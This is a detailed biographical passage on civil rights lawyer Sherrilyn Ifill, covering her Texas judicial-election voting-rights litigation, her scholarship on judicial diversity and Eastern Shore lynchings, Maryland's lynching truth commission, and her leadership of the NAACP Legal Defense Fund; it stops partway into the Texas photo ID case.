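# Sherrilyn Ifill: civil rights litigator, law professor and leader of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund

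## Education and early voting-rights litigation, to 1993

Sherrilyn Ifill, born in New York City in 1962, is an American civil rights lawyer and law professor. From 1988 to 1993 she litigated voting-rights cases for the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF). She then taught for twenty years at the University of Maryland's law school, and in 2007 she published *On the Courthouse Lawn*, a book on lynching. She returned to LDF in 2013 as president and director-counsel, running the organisation and directing its legal work until 2022. She is now a professor at Howard University School of Law and the founding director of Howard's 14th Amendment Center for Law and Democracy (Maryland Carey Law, 2025). The Fourteenth Amendment, added to the US Constitution in 1868, grants citizenship by birth and guarantees due process and equal protection.

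### Training and first jobs

Ifill said in NYU Law's *Alumnus/Alumna of the Month* that she had wanted to be a civil rights lawyer from the age of nine or ten. Her father, a social worker, followed politics closely, and he and her older sister made her watch the Watergate hearings, where she first saw the Texas congresswoman Barbara Jordan. She earned a degree in English from Vassar College in 1984 and a law degree from New York University in 1987. In Vassar Quarterly's *Shaping the Civil Rights Discourse* (2015), she described the law school as "filled with students interested in public interest law".

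Ifill spent her first law-school summer working for A. Leon Higginbotham Jr., a federal appeals judge who also wrote histories of race in American law, and her second at the United Nations Centre for Human Rights in Geneva. She came into contact with the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) through a seminar on race and law taught by one of its lawyers, Ronald Ellis. After a one-year fellowship at the American Civil Liberties Union, she took a position at LDF that was supposed to last one year but became permanent. LDF's *Sherrilyn Ifill (LDF 2013-2022)* dates her arrival as assistant counsel to 1988.

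Writers often confuse LDF with the NAACP, the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People. The NAACP is a membership organisation, while LDF is a civil rights law organisation that represents clients in court. Thurgood Marshall, later the first Black justice of the Supreme Court, founded LDF in 1940 as an offshoot of the NAACP, and it has been fully independent since 1957. The confusion was common enough that LDF corrected it on its letterhead. A sheet filed with LDF's *Motion for Interim Relief and Stay Pending Appeal* in 1993 carries a notice that LDF is not part of the NAACP and has had its own board, staff, office and budget for more than thirty years.

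### Section 2 and vote dilution

Ifill's work at LDF centered on Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which bars voting rules that discriminate by race. Plaintiffs enforce it by suing after a rule is in place. Some such rules keep people from voting. Others let everybody vote but give a minority little chance of electing the candidates it prefers, which lawyers call vote dilution. Vote-dilution suits often challenge at-large elections, in which all the voters of a city or county vote on every seat.

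In a hypothetical county that elects ten judges, a fifth of the voters are Black, everyone turns out, and the vote splits exactly along racial lines. If the whole county votes on each seat, the candidate Black voters prefer loses all ten races by 80% to 20%. With ten districts of equal size instead, Black voters can elect two judges if they live close enough together to form the majority in two districts.

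That gap does not by itself prove a violation. Section 2 states expressly that it gives no group a right to seats in proportion to its numbers. In 1982 Congress relieved plaintiffs of having to prove that officials meant to discriminate, a burden the Supreme Court had imposed in *Mobile v. Bolden* (1980). Under the new "results test", plaintiffs could win by showing that minority voters had less opportunity than others "to participate in the political process and to elect representatives of their choice". The phrase "representatives of their choice" later became a major point of dispute in Texas.

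In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court set out how to apply the test. Plaintiffs first had to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a single district, that it voted cohesively, and that the white majority voted enough as a bloc to usually defeat the minority's candidate. If they did, the judge then weighed the "totality of circumstances", including any history of official discrimination, racial appeals in campaigns, and how often minority candidates had won.

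### The Houston case

In about Ifill's second week at LDF, its director-counsel, Julius Chambers, sent her to Texas, where callers wanted LDF to look at how the state elected its judges. She recalled in a 2018 interview with the podcast company CAFE that she had never spent time in the South and was "scared to death". She began working with a group of Black residents of Harris County, which includes Houston, and stayed with their case for five years.

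The League of United Latin American Citizens (LULAC) and ten individual voters, not LDF, started the lawsuit in July 1988, as Judge Patrick Higginbotham (1993) recounted in *League of United Latin American Citizens, Council No. 4434 v. Clements*. (He is not the judge Ifill had worked for.) The Houston Lawyers' Association, a group of Black attorneys registered to vote in Harris County, joined on the plaintiffs' side the following March. LDF represented the association and several individual voters.

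The plaintiffs first challenged judicial elections across the whole state, then narrowed the case to ten counties: Harris, Dallas, Tarrant, Bexar, Travis, Jefferson, Lubbock, Crosby, Ector and Midland. Some later opinions refer to nine counties because two of the ten shared a judicial district. Voters in each district elected their trial judges at large, and each candidate ran for a separately numbered post, so 25 vacancies meant 25 district-wide races. Separate races prevented single-shot voting, which is possible when one race fills many seats. Voters in a minority each cast one vote for their favourite and withhold the rest, which sometimes wins that candidate the last seat.

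The figures were starkest in Harris County, where 20 per cent of the population and 3 of the 59 district judges were African American, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Houston Lawyers' Association v. Attorney General of Texas* (1991). Chambers, Ralston and colleagues (1990) wrote in *Houston Lawyers' Association v. Attorney General of Texas Brief for Petitioner* that Black candidates had won 2 of the 17 contested general elections for district judge they had entered there since 1980.

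After a week-long trial, Judge Lucius Bunton of the federal district court in West Texas found in November 1989 that the at-large system violated Section 2 in every district at issue. He rejected the separate constitutional claim because the plaintiffs had not proved discriminatory intent, so their victory depended on the 1982 amendment. When the legislature did not produce a new system, he ordered a temporary one for 1990, with smaller districts and no party labels. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, suspended his order while it heard the state's appeal.

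The full Fifth Circuit reversed him on 28 September 1990, by seven votes to six on the central question. Writing for the majority, Judge Gee (1990), in *LULAC v. Clements Opinion*, held that the results test did not apply to judicial elections at all. The majority reasoned that Congress had plainly excluded judges by choosing the word "representatives", because every federal court to consider the matter before 1982 had concluded that judges were not representatives.

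Patrick Higginbotham thought this reading wrong but agreed with the outcome because of the nature of a trial judge's job. A legislator, or a justice on a state's highest court, decides as one member of a group, whereas a Texas trial judge decides alone and has authority over the area that elects him. Higginbotham regarded each judgeship as a single office, like a mayor's, that cannot be divided among districts. He also thought smaller districts would backfire, since a few judges would answer mainly to minority voters and the others would hardly answer to them at all. Judge Johnson, dissenting, replied that the Act "focuses on the voter, not the elected official".

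At the Supreme Court, Chambers and colleagues had to defeat both theories. Against Higginbotham's, they argued that what a judge does after an election has no bearing on whether the election was fair, that Congress had disapproved of blanket exemptions from Section 2, and that Texas could protect its legitimate interests at the remedy stage.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Fifth Circuit by six votes to three on 20 June 1991. In *Chisom v. Roemer*, a companion case about elections to the Louisiana Supreme Court, it had addressed the word "representatives" and held that Section 2 covers judicial elections. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority in the Houston case, extended that holding to trial judges who sit alone. He wrote that once a state chooses to elect its judges, it must run those elections in compliance with the Act.

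Stevens gave two examples of the problems that would arise if Section 2 exempted offices with only one holder. A county could close its polls at noon, which kept minority voters from voting, and Section 2 would not apply. Or a state could draw a grotesquely shaped district to distort the racial balance of its electorate, and no court could examine the result, even if the state's reason for the shape was trivial.

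Stevens still allowed courts to consider Higginbotham's concerns, but at a later stage of the case. Texas's interest in having the same area elect a judge and fall under that judge's authority could not keep a suit out of court, but it was "a legitimate factor to be considered" in deciding whether a violation had occurred. Stevens left the lower courts to decide how much weight to give it. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissented in a single sentence that referred to his longer dissent in *Chisom*. He had argued there that the ordinary meaning of "representatives" leaves out judges, a reading that would have barred all vote-dilution claims in judicial elections.

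### Defeat in the Fifth Circuit

In January 1993 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit upheld Bunton's findings for the plaintiffs everywhere except Travis County, in a 216-page opinion (The Texas Observer, 1993). The full court then decided, on its own motion, to rehear the case.

Meanwhile the Texas attorney general, Dan Morales, agreed with the plaintiffs on a proposed settlement under which 152 judges would run in districts smaller than a county and 22 would still run at large. The chief justice of Texas, who was a defendant, and two trial judges who had joined the case refused to sign, and the legislature did not enact the plan into law. The Fifth Circuit declined to send the case back for approval of the settlement. It held that an attorney general could not overrule his own clients and that a federal court should not give a political faction what it had failed to get through politics.

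In *Chisom*, the Louisiana case, all the parties instead agreed to a settlement, which the state legislature enacted in 1992 by the required two-thirds vote. The law created a temporary extra judgeship whose holder would sit with the state supreme court, and later a permanent supreme court district covering Orleans Parish, which is the city of New Orleans. The plaintiffs obtained a new way of electing judges without a court weighing the state's interests against theirs.

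In Texas the full court did weigh them, and in August 1993 it reversed the judgment in every county. Higginbotham wrote the opinion.

Most of the opinion concerns party. Bunton had considered it enough that Black and white voters preferred different candidates, and had excluded evidence about why. Higginbotham held that this was a mistake, because Section 2 protects voters against defeat "on account of race or color", not against defeat because they belong to the weaker party. In every judicial race in Dallas County, 99 per cent of Black voters backed the Democrat and most white voters backed the Republican. But white Republicans voted for Black Republicans as readily as for white ones. Carolyn Wright, a Black Republican, took 77 per cent of the white vote against a white Democrat, more than any other Republican in the races studied.

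The Houston Lawyers' Association objected that this brought back the intent requirement Congress had abolished in 1982, but applied it to voters' motives instead of legislators'. Higginbotham answered that Congress had abolished only the need to prove a discriminatory purpose behind the election system, and that the Senate's report on the amendment had itself defined racial bloc voting as voting in which race is the main determinant of political preference. The plaintiffs also argued that the parties in Texas stood in for racial groups. He accepted that this could happen but found no proof of it in the record, since both parties had recruited minority lawyers as candidates and white voters made up most of the Democratic Party even in several Republican counties.

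The plaintiffs had also pointed to the small number of minority judges, but the court found that few minority lawyers met the legal qualifications for the job. In Harris County, Black lawyers made up at most 3.8 per cent of those eligible, while 5.1 per cent of the judges were Black. The plaintiffs replied that state discrimination in education had kept the number of eligible minority lawyers small. Higginbotham held that the Voting Rights Act did not cover that problem. He also found that the plaintiffs had not shown that past discrimination had reduced Black registration or turnout.

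The court then considered the interest in county-wide judges, which it called "linkage". Higginbotham held that the interest was substantial and that its weight was a question of law for the appeals court, rather than a matter for evidence county by county. He reasoned that a judge who answers to the whole county is less likely to favour one neighbourhood, or to appear to. Plaintiffs could therefore overcome the interest only with substantial proof of dilution, and a marginal case would fail.

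Weighing the state's interest made no difference to the result in six of the counties, because the court found no vote dilution there. It did matter in Bexar, Jefferson and Harris, and therefore to LDF's clients. The Harris County evidence did not fit a purely partisan explanation. In 1982, a good year for Democrats, white and Hispanic Democrats won 12 of 14 races for district judge, while Black Democrats won 1 of 3. Three races is a tiny sample, and the court pointed out that Black candidates had won 9 of 16 contested Democratic primaries. It also counted victories by Hispanic and white candidates whom Black voters had preferred, bringing the total to 14 wins in 40 judicial races. Still, Higginbotham conceded that party explained the defeats "largely, although not entirely", and he declined to say whether the evidence would have been enough without the state's competing interest.

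Higginbotham also returned to his 1990 argument that smaller districts might give Black voters in Harris County control over perhaps ten judges and no vote on the other forty-nine, any of whom might hear their cases. The plaintiffs answered with alternatives such as cumulative voting, which lets each voter cast several votes for one candidate, so that a minority can elect someone while the whole county still votes for every judge. Higginbotham rejected this, reasoning that plaintiffs who had sued to end at-large elections could not now propose a remedy that kept them. That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's summary of the case, in which the plaintiffs had proposed "modified at-large structures" as well as smaller districts.

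The plaintiffs appealed again, asking in the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Texas Attorney General Petition* whether the Fifth Circuit had disobeyed the 1991 ruling by judging the state's interest itself instead of letting the trial court do so first. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in *League of United Latin American Citizens v. Attorney General of Texas* (1994), an order of 18 January that gave no reasons, and Texas kept its county-wide elections.

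### Ifill's part in the case

Ifill was one of the lawyers in *Houston Lawyers' Association*, which biographical notes often say she "successfully litigated". The cover of the Supreme Court brief lists her with Chambers and Charles Stephen Ralston, both also of LDF, and Gabrielle McDonald, who practised in Austin. Chambers argued the case, and the official report of the decision names only him and Ralston as the association's counsel. Ifill was four years out of law school and, as she told NYU Law, too junior to "argue my own case". But she had gone to Houston to investigate the claim at the outset, and by her own account she worked on it throughout her time at LDF, so the official report understates her role.

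"Successfully" is the more doubtful word, because the victory settled which elections Section 2 covers but did not change any election in Houston. Harvard Magazine's *Civil Rights Attorney Sherrilyn Ifill to Receive 2022 Radcliffe Medal* described the case more carefully, crediting it with extending the Voting Rights Act to elections for judges. Strictly, *Chisom* did that, and the Houston case applied the rule to trial judges. Ifill told NYU Law that her side won "on a critical issue" and then lost its effort to change how Texas chose judges, which she called a tough blow.

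Ifill told CAFE that she litigated many other cases in those years in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Arkansas, travelling through the Mississippi Delta, but she did not name them. She said she came to believe through that work that a civil rights lawyer's platform exists "to tell the stories of my clients and not my own". In 1993 she left LDF to teach at Maryland. She felt that she had never had the chance in the Texas litigation to explain why racial diversity on the bench matters, and she took up the question in her scholarship.

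## Law teaching at Maryland and the book on lynching, 1993–2012

At Maryland, Ifill mainly taught constitutional law and civil procedure, the rules for how a lawsuit runs. She also led civil rights seminars and, as Vassar Quarterly reported, founded law clinics on environmental justice and on the re-entry of people leaving prison. In a clinic, law students handle real clients' cases, supervised by a professor who is a licensed lawyer.

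The re-entry clinic challenged the legal barriers that people face after prison, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund describes it as one of the earliest in the country to do so. State and federal laws can keep people with convictions from living in public housing, working in licensed trades or voting, even after the sentence ends. Some of these restrictions apply automatically, even if the judge never mentioned them at sentencing.

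### Impartiality and the racial make-up of the bench

In *Judging the Judges*, Ifill (1997) based her case for racial diversity among judges on the Fourteenth Amendment, which courts read as entitling people to an impartial judge. Courts usually apply that guarantee to the individual judge, asking, for example, whether the judge has a financial stake in the case. Ifill argued that it should also require the bench as a whole to be impartial, which she called structural impartiality. A bench meets this standard when its judges come from diverse backgrounds, because the interaction of their viewpoints makes any one perspective less likely to dominate. On her reading, a disproportionately white bench in a place with a large minority population violates the Amendment, even if no judge on it is personally prejudiced.

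She also wrote that Black judges still had to pass a "race test" to prove they were impartial. That suspicion depends on treating a white judge's background as neutral, the assumption she challenged in her theory.

In a 2000 article, Ifill argued that the quality of judicial decisions was a more important reason for diversity on the bench than the usual ones, that Black judges serve as role models and raise public confidence in the courts. She thought the usual arguments had drawn attention away from it. A Black judge can be a role model whatever he or she decides, but Ifill wanted minority communities' experience to enter the reasoning. She concluded that reformers should look for judges able and willing to represent those communities' values and perspectives, and not consider only a candidate's race.

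The obvious objection is that judges, unlike legislators, have no constituents and would break their oath by favouring the people who elected them. Ifill replied that judges already have a representative function, which the "myth of judicial impartiality" hides. She used "representation" to mean bringing a community's perspective into deliberation rather than ruling for its members. The distinction is sound but would be hard to maintain in practice, because a judge picked for willingness to represent a community would face even more of the suspicion Ifill complained about.

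Her theory also fits appeals courts, where several judges confer on each case, better than the state trial courts discussed in the 1997 article. A trial judge usually sits alone, so diversity among trial judges can balance a court's work across many cases but does much less within any one case.

### Two lynchings on the Eastern Shore

Ifill came to the subject of lynching through members of the Jersey Heights Neighborhood Association in Salisbury, on Maryland's Eastern Shore, who first told her about the lynchings of Matthew Williams and George Armwood. She dedicated a 2003 law review article, *Creating a Truth and Reconciliation Commission for Lynching*, to these residents. Four years later she put the two killings at the centre of her book, *On the Courthouse Lawn*.

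Williams, who was 23, had worked for nine years for Daniel Elliott, a box-factory owner in Salisbury, and earned 15 cents an hour. The Washington Post's *MD studied its complicity in lynchings. Are reparations next?* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of how Elliott died, neither of which was ever tested at trial. In one, Williams shot Elliott after an argument over a raise and then shot himself, and Elliott's son shot Williams again as Williams tried to flee. In the other, the son owed Williams money and shot both men when Williams asked Elliott to help him recover it.

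A mob took Williams from his hospital bed and hanged him on the courthouse lawn on 4 December 1931, the date given in the Kirkus review of *The Silent Shore*. The historian Charles Chavis said in an interview broadcast by WESA (2020) that thousands watched, among them police, politicians and religious leaders. Members of the mob cut off several of Williams's toes as souvenirs. They dragged his body behind a truck to a Black neighbourhood, tied it to a lamppost and burned it while firefighters looked on. A grand jury heard 124 witnesses and indicted nobody.

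Armwood died less than two years later in Princess Anne, a short distance to the south. YES! Magazine's *Truth and Reconciliation for Lynching Victims and Their Families* retells the case from Ifill's book. Police arrested Armwood for allegedly assaulting a white woman. Lynch mobs were already forming at the Princess Anne jail, so police moved him through two other counties to Baltimore. Officials in Princess Anne, under pressure from white constituents, then ordered him back. A local judge promised the governor that Armwood would be safe.

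On the night of 18 October 1933, hundreds of white men, women and boys gathered outside the jail. They threw bricks at the state police guarding it, forced their way in and found Armwood hiding under a mattress. They stabbed him, dragged him through the streets and hanged him near the home of the judge who had made the promise, then burned his body in front of the courthouse. Black children saw the remains in a lumberyard the next morning on their way to school. Ifill's 2003 article puts the crowd at nearly 3,000. Witnesses at the inquest would not identify anyone in the mob, and a contemporary newspaper headline reported that 21 witnesses had seen "only strangers".

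### The argument of *On the Courthouse Lawn*

The book opens with a dispute over a statue in Easton, another Eastern Shore town. Residents proposed a monument to Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist born into slavery in that county. The proposal split the town along racial lines, according to the Kirkus review of *On the Courthouse Lawn*. A white veterans' group insisted that the courthouse lawn was for people who had died for their country, although its most prominent monument honoured 84 local men who had died fighting for the Confederacy. Douglass had once been jailed at that courthouse as a runaway. Isaiah Fountain, a Black man accused of rape in 1919, was later hanged there after narrowly escaping a lynch mob. His conviction rested on testimony Ifill considered worthless.

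The location matters to Ifill's argument because it made the lynchings public. The killers in Salisbury and Princess Anne acted in front of the courthouse, with police present, and expected no punishment, and nobody in town could plausibly claim afterwards not to have known.

Ifill extends responsibility beyond the few people who tied the rope to the hundreds or thousands who watched, cheered or helped, and argues that lynching depended on them. She told Beacon Broadside in *A Q&A with Sherrilyn Ifill* (2018) that a main reason she wrote the book was to understand how "housewives and pharmacists and law students" could take part in such cruelty or watch without intervening.

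Institutions were also complicit, and the book has separate chapters on the legal system and local newspapers. In the 2003 article, Ifill wrote that the press, the church and the criminal justice system had all played a central part in fostering and condoning lynching. Inquests regularly concluded that the victim had died "at the hands of parties unknown". Some journalists contributed to the violent climate, while others took risks to report the truth and faced mobs themselves. According to Publishers Weekly, Ifill also included business leaders and reconstructed their relationships with the judges, policemen and editors.

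Ifill argued that lynching did lasting harm. She saw it as an attack on a whole Black community, a warning against voting, disputing wages or competing with white businesses. In a line from the book quoted by the International Center for Transitional Justice, she wrote that lynching and the threat of it "helped regulate and restrict all aspects of black advancement, independence, and citizenship". Afterwards the towns stopped talking about the lynchings. Ifill argued that this silence left Black residents with good reason to distrust their white neighbours and local government, and that it also damaged white families, including those whose children were taken to watch.

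Grand jury results, inquests and press reports document the complicity well, but the damage across generations is harder to show. Ifill wrote in 2003 that white children who saw lynchings were "undoubtedly psychologically scarred", and supported this with one man's account of what he had witnessed as a child. Black families certainly passed down memories. More than fifty years after Armwood's death, his cousin Mary told her granddaughter how the mob had dragged his body past their house "so that we could see it". Her account shows that the fear lasted, but not how much lynching, as distinct from segregation or poor schools, held back Black residents of the Eastern Shore.

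Estimates of the number of lynching victims vary. Ifill's article cites a Tuskegee Institute figure of nearly 3,500 Black people killed nationwide, while the publisher's description of *On the Courthouse Lawn* (2007) gives nearly 5,000. The Washington Post puts the current estimate at 6,500, partly because researchers added some 2,000 cases in 2020.

Ifill concluded that the towns where the killings happened owe repair, since their residents feel the effects most. She proposed gravestones for victims in unmarked graves, public apologies, commemorative public spaces and compulsory school programmes on local lynchings. She also proposed compensation for people whose family homes or businesses were destroyed in the aftermath.

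### Truth and reconciliation as a remedy

Ifill's model was South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up after apartheid ended. Such a commission takes public testimony, examines records, publishes an account of what happened and recommends ways to repair the harm, but it does not try anyone. South Africa's could also grant amnesty to perpetrators who fully disclosed politically motivated crimes, which gave them a reason to talk.

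That bargain was of little use for lynchings in the 1930s, because most of the killers were dead. A commission on lynching therefore has to rely on archives, descendants and the few surviving witnesses. Ifill still preferred a commission to prosecution as the main remedy. She supported the trials of ageing murderers from the civil rights era, but a trial determines only whether the defendant is guilty. A commission can examine the spectators, the newspaper and the sheriff who looked away, even decades after any trial has become impossible.

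A truth commission's weakness is that it usually cannot carry out its own proposals. Ereshnee Naidu-Silverman, a South African specialist in such bodies, told YES! Magazine that truth commissions have to manage expectations and that the recommendations are "what's going to count". Even if a commission establishes who failed to act in 1933, it cannot make a legislature pay compensation or neighbours trust each other.

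### Reviews and the question of inherited responsibility

The trade reviews were favourable. Publishers Weekly called Ifill's research "detailed, empathetic and unflinching" and found the book ultimately hopeful. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and described it as an "intriguing, immodest proposal" that deserved discussion and action. The book was a finalist for the 2008 Hurston/Wright Legacy Award for nonfiction.

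Neither review addresses the objection a town council would probably raise first, that current residents did not commit these crimes. Many were not yet born, and some come from families that moved in later. Ifill's best answer concerns institutions. A county government, a court or a newspaper can outlive everyone who worked for it in 1933, and it keeps its old property and debts, so it can reasonably be held responsible for its old wrongs too. There is also a precedent for government compensation. Ifill points out in her 2003 article that the United States regularly compensated foreign governments when mobs lynched their citizens. Black American families had no foreign government to make such claims for them.

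The answer is weaker for individuals. Ifill wrote that white people living in communities where lynching occurred could not claim to be "free from the responsibility to address lynching". Her claim is persuasive when applied to people who watched and kept quiet. It can also support a duty for their grandchildren to stop hiding the history and to help pay what the county owes through their taxes, but it does not make the grandchildren guilty.

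### Maryland's commission

Beacon Press reissued the book in August 2018 as a tenth-anniversary edition, with a new afterword by Ifill and a foreword by Bryan Stevenson, founder of the Equal Justice Initiative. The Alabama legal organisation documents lynchings and had opened a national memorial to the victims that April. Ifill told Beacon Broadside that Americans had become more willing to face the subject, and she gave Stevenson's project most of the credit. The publisher's page for *On the Courthouse Lawn* (2018) quotes the Equal Justice Initiative praising her "extraordinary work on lynching".

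Maryland created its Lynching Truth and Reconciliation Commission the following year, the first state-sponsored body of its kind in the country. The bill grew out of research by Nicholas Creary, a historian at Bowie State University, who had been studying Maryland lynchings with his undergraduates for about five years. When they had found at least 40, he took the list to his state delegate, Joseline Peña-Melnyk, who sponsored the bill. The Daily Record's *Lynching Truth and Reconciliation Commission begins work to address atrocities* (2019) credits Creary with the idea but notes that Ifill had called for such a commission in her book. YES! Magazine wrote that her suggestions were "coming to life".

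The commission's public documents give Ifill little credit. Neither its statute, the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Lynching Truth and Reconciliation Commission*, nor the announcement of its final report mentions her. When WESA's interviewer asked Chavis, the vice-chair, where the idea had come from, he talked about Maryland's neglected history and did not name her. Others had also been considering truth commissions as a remedy. *Racial Reconciliation in Mississippi* (Labuda, 2011) had evaluated a proposal for one in that state.

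Still, the organisers clearly knew her work. Ifill gave the keynote address at the commission's launch in September 2019, and the Maryland Lynching Memorial's web page opens with a quotation from her book. The evidence supports calling her a respected forerunner whose book made the case publicly twelve years earlier, but it does not show that the book led to the commission.

The commission differed from Ifill's design in one respect, since she had wanted repair to be locally based and this was a state body. The law did, however, require it to hold hearings in the areas where lynchings had occurred. Ifill did not object to the state's role. History News Network's *Maryland Commission Sets Out To Investigate State's Lynching History* quotes her as saying, "It is really vital that this not be seen as some private effort." The law let a staff member from the attorney general's office issue subpoenas,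 and it let the commission investigate the role of governments and news media, the institutions Ifill had singled out.

The law first set a deadline of December 2021 for the final report, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Maryland Lynching Truth and Reconciliation Commission* (2023) extended it to December 2025. The commission held 14 hearings in 10 counties and researched 42 killings. It excluded four, one of which had happened outside Maryland, and documented 38 deaths between 1854 and 1933, ending with Armwood's. The 38 included Frederick Pearce, an enslaved boy of 14 whom a mob hanged in 1861 and whose case was missing from the state archives' catalogue. Some people learned from the commission that their ancestor had been lynched, and descendants of perpetrators came forward wanting to make amends.

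The Maryland Lynching Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2025) submitted a 630-page report on 9 December with 84 recommendations. Some closely resemble Ifill's, including apologies, memorials and teaching about lynching in schools. Others concern current policy. *Report calls for acknowledging Maryland's lynching history* (Pitts, 2025) lists annual bias training for judges and police, and an end to qualified immunity, a legal protection against civil suits, for officers who violate their training or department policy.

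The commission went well beyond the compensation for destroyed homes and businesses that Ifill had suggested. It proposed $100,000 for each descendant of a lynching victim and $10,000 for each descendant of people who had lived in the terrorised communities. It took both amounts, adjusted to present values, from anti-lynching bills that Maryland legislators had drafted in the 1930s but never passed. The report gives no estimate of the total cost.

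The commission defended the wider payments on the same premise as Ifill's book, that lynching was a system for subjugating a whole community. It also argued that murder has no statute of limitations, which is true but does not help much when no suspect is alive to charge. The case for paying people today depends on the claim that the harm continues, and it is much harder to put a dollar value on continuing harm than on a burned house.

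In January 2026 Governor Wes Moore's office would not commit to any of the recommendations before completing a full review. Moore had vetoed a separate bill to study reparations for slavery the year before, saying that Maryland had studied the subject enough and that he wanted to act. The legislature overrode the veto in December 2025.

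## Leading the Legal Defense Fund, 2013–2022

John Payton, LDF's sixth president and director-counsel, died in March 2012. Debo Adegbile, one of its senior lawyers, ran the organisation in the interim. AFRO's *Ifill Named to Head NAACP Legal Defense Fund* reported that LDF announced on 19 November that Ifill would start in January 2013. She was the second woman in the post, after Elaine Jones, although TIME later called her the first.

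The director-counsel hires the lawyers, raises the money and decides which issues LDF will take on. Julius Chambers had used that authority to send Ifill to Texas in 1988. As director-counsel, Ifill set the priorities and staff lawyers argued the cases. Her first priority was to defend civil rights statutes that opponents were attacking as unconstitutional, which she told BET had to take up much of LDF's work.

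### Money and staff

The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Sherrilyn Ifill to Step Down After Nearly a Decade of LDF Leadership* (2021) credits her with a fivefold increase in staff, annual budget and endowment. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *N A A C P Legal Defense And Educational Fund Inc* show large growth, but spending grew closer to threefold.

| Year to June | Contributions | Spending | Net assets |
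|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $7.5m | $15.4m | $42.4m |
| 2016 | $11.5m | $15.2m | $42.7m |
| 2019 | $34.2m | $23.2m | $80.5m |
| 2020 | $148.3m | $26.8m | $202.6m |
| 2021 | $169.5m | $42.5m | $341.1m |
| 2022 | $87.4m | $48.7m | $360.6m |

The staff figures also show less than fivefold growth. TheHub.news reported, without giving a source, that the staff grew from 55 to more than 150. Intellispect's *NAACP Legal Defense and Education Fund*, a data aggregator's profile, lists 185 employees in June 2022, three months after Ifill left, which would be a little over three times the starting number. The endowment claim is more plausible, because net assets, which include more than the endowment, grew eightfold between 2013 and 2021.

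Almost all of this growth came in the second half of her tenure. LDF spent slightly less in 2016 than in 2013. In late 2019, the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network, gave LDF $15 million. Inside Philanthropy's *New Funding and New Alliances Fuel a Stepped Up Legal Push* reported that the money would help pay for a southern office and more research. Donations surged after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *MacKenzie Scott Showers $1.7 Billion on Nonprofits, Mostly Groups Fighting for Equity* lists LDF among the recipients of Scott's gifts that year.

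According to Generation Foundation's *The Legal Defense Fund*, a funder's account, much of the money LDF received after Floyd's death was restricted to particular purposes, and LDF lacked flexible money to train staff and build its infrastructure.

Ifill and her deputy, Janai Nelson, also created the Thurgood Marshall Institute, LDF's division for research, advocacy campaigns and archives. Ifill told Inside Philanthropy that LDF needed room for "the intellectual work that undergirds effective law and policy transformation". A research division can study a problem before anybody has a case to bring, without being limited by the facts of particular plaintiffs or by court deadlines.

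The Legal Defense Fund launched the Marshall-Motley Scholars Program in January 2021 to increase the supply of civil rights lawyers. CBS News' *Single anonymous donor gives $40 million to fund 50 civil rights lawyers* reported that the gift would put 50 students through law school. In return, each student promises eight years of racial justice work in the South, beginning with a two-year fellowship. The program had supported 50 scholars by January 2026, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Celebrates Five Years of Innovative Program Training the Next Generation* (2026). It will not be clear until the 2030s whether they stay in this work, since a student who started a three-year law degree in autumn 2021 would not complete the eight years before 2032.

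### Preclearance and *Shelby County v. Holder*

Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act applied before a new voting rule took effect, unlike Section 2, which Ifill had used in Houston. Under its preclearance requirement, certain states and counties could not enforce any change in their voting laws until the US attorney general or a federal court in Washington approved it. To get approval, they had to show that the change had no discriminatory purpose or effect. The requirement covered most of the South and scattered places elsewhere, including three boroughs of New York City.

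Under a formula in Section 4, places needed approval if they had used literacy tests or similar devices and had low voter registration or turnout in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 or 1972. Congress renewed preclearance for another 25 years in 2006 without changing the formula.

LDF had already defended the requirement once, in a 2009 case brought by a small Texas utility district. NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *John Payton (LDF 2008–2012)* calls that case a victory, but the Supreme Court decided it on a narrow ground and warned that the formula looked out of date. Shelby County, Alabama, then brought the challenge the Court had invited. Adegbile argued for LDF's clients, Black residents of the county, in February 2013, weeks after Ifill took office.

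The Court ruled for the county by five votes to four that June. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that requiring states to get federal permission to change their own laws was an extraordinary intrusion, and that requiring it of only some states departed from their equal standing. He wrote that Congress could justify this only by present conditions, but the formula for choosing those states relied on data some forty years old. In Mississippi, about 7 per cent of Black adults and 70 per cent of white adults were registered to vote in 1965, but by 2004 the Black rate was higher than the white rate.

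LDF's side answered that preclearance had helped produce those gains and was still stopping discrimination. One of LDF's clients, Ernest Montgomery, had lost his city council seat in Calera after officials redrew his majority-Black district, and he won it back only because the Justice Department enforced Section 5. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, compared the ruling to throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. She also cited a study showing that the covered places had under a quarter of the country's population but 56 per cent of the successful Section 2 suits.

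That study is LDF's best evidence because it rebuts Roberts's argument about present conditions. It does not fully justify the formula, which still covered some places with good records and missed some with bad ones. Roberts struck down only the formula and left Section 5 in place, so Congress could restore preclearance by writing a new formula. Congress has not done so, and preclearance has since applied only where a court orders it for a particular place.

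Ifill told TIME that the decision removed a "screen for voter suppression" in the covered states and that other states then copied their tactics.

### The Texas photo ID law

The first test came within hours of the *Shelby County* ruling, when Texas announced that it would enforce SB 14. The 2011 law required people voting in person to show one of a short list of photo IDs, which included a driving licence, a passport and a concealed-handgun licence but not a student card. A federal court had refused to preclear the law in 2012.

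Marc Veasey, a Black Democratic congressman from Fort Worth, sued, as did the Justice Department and several other groups of plaintiffs. LDF represented a young voters' organisation and Imani Clark, a student at a historically Black university who could no longer use her university ID to vote. Nelson was LDF's lead counsel.

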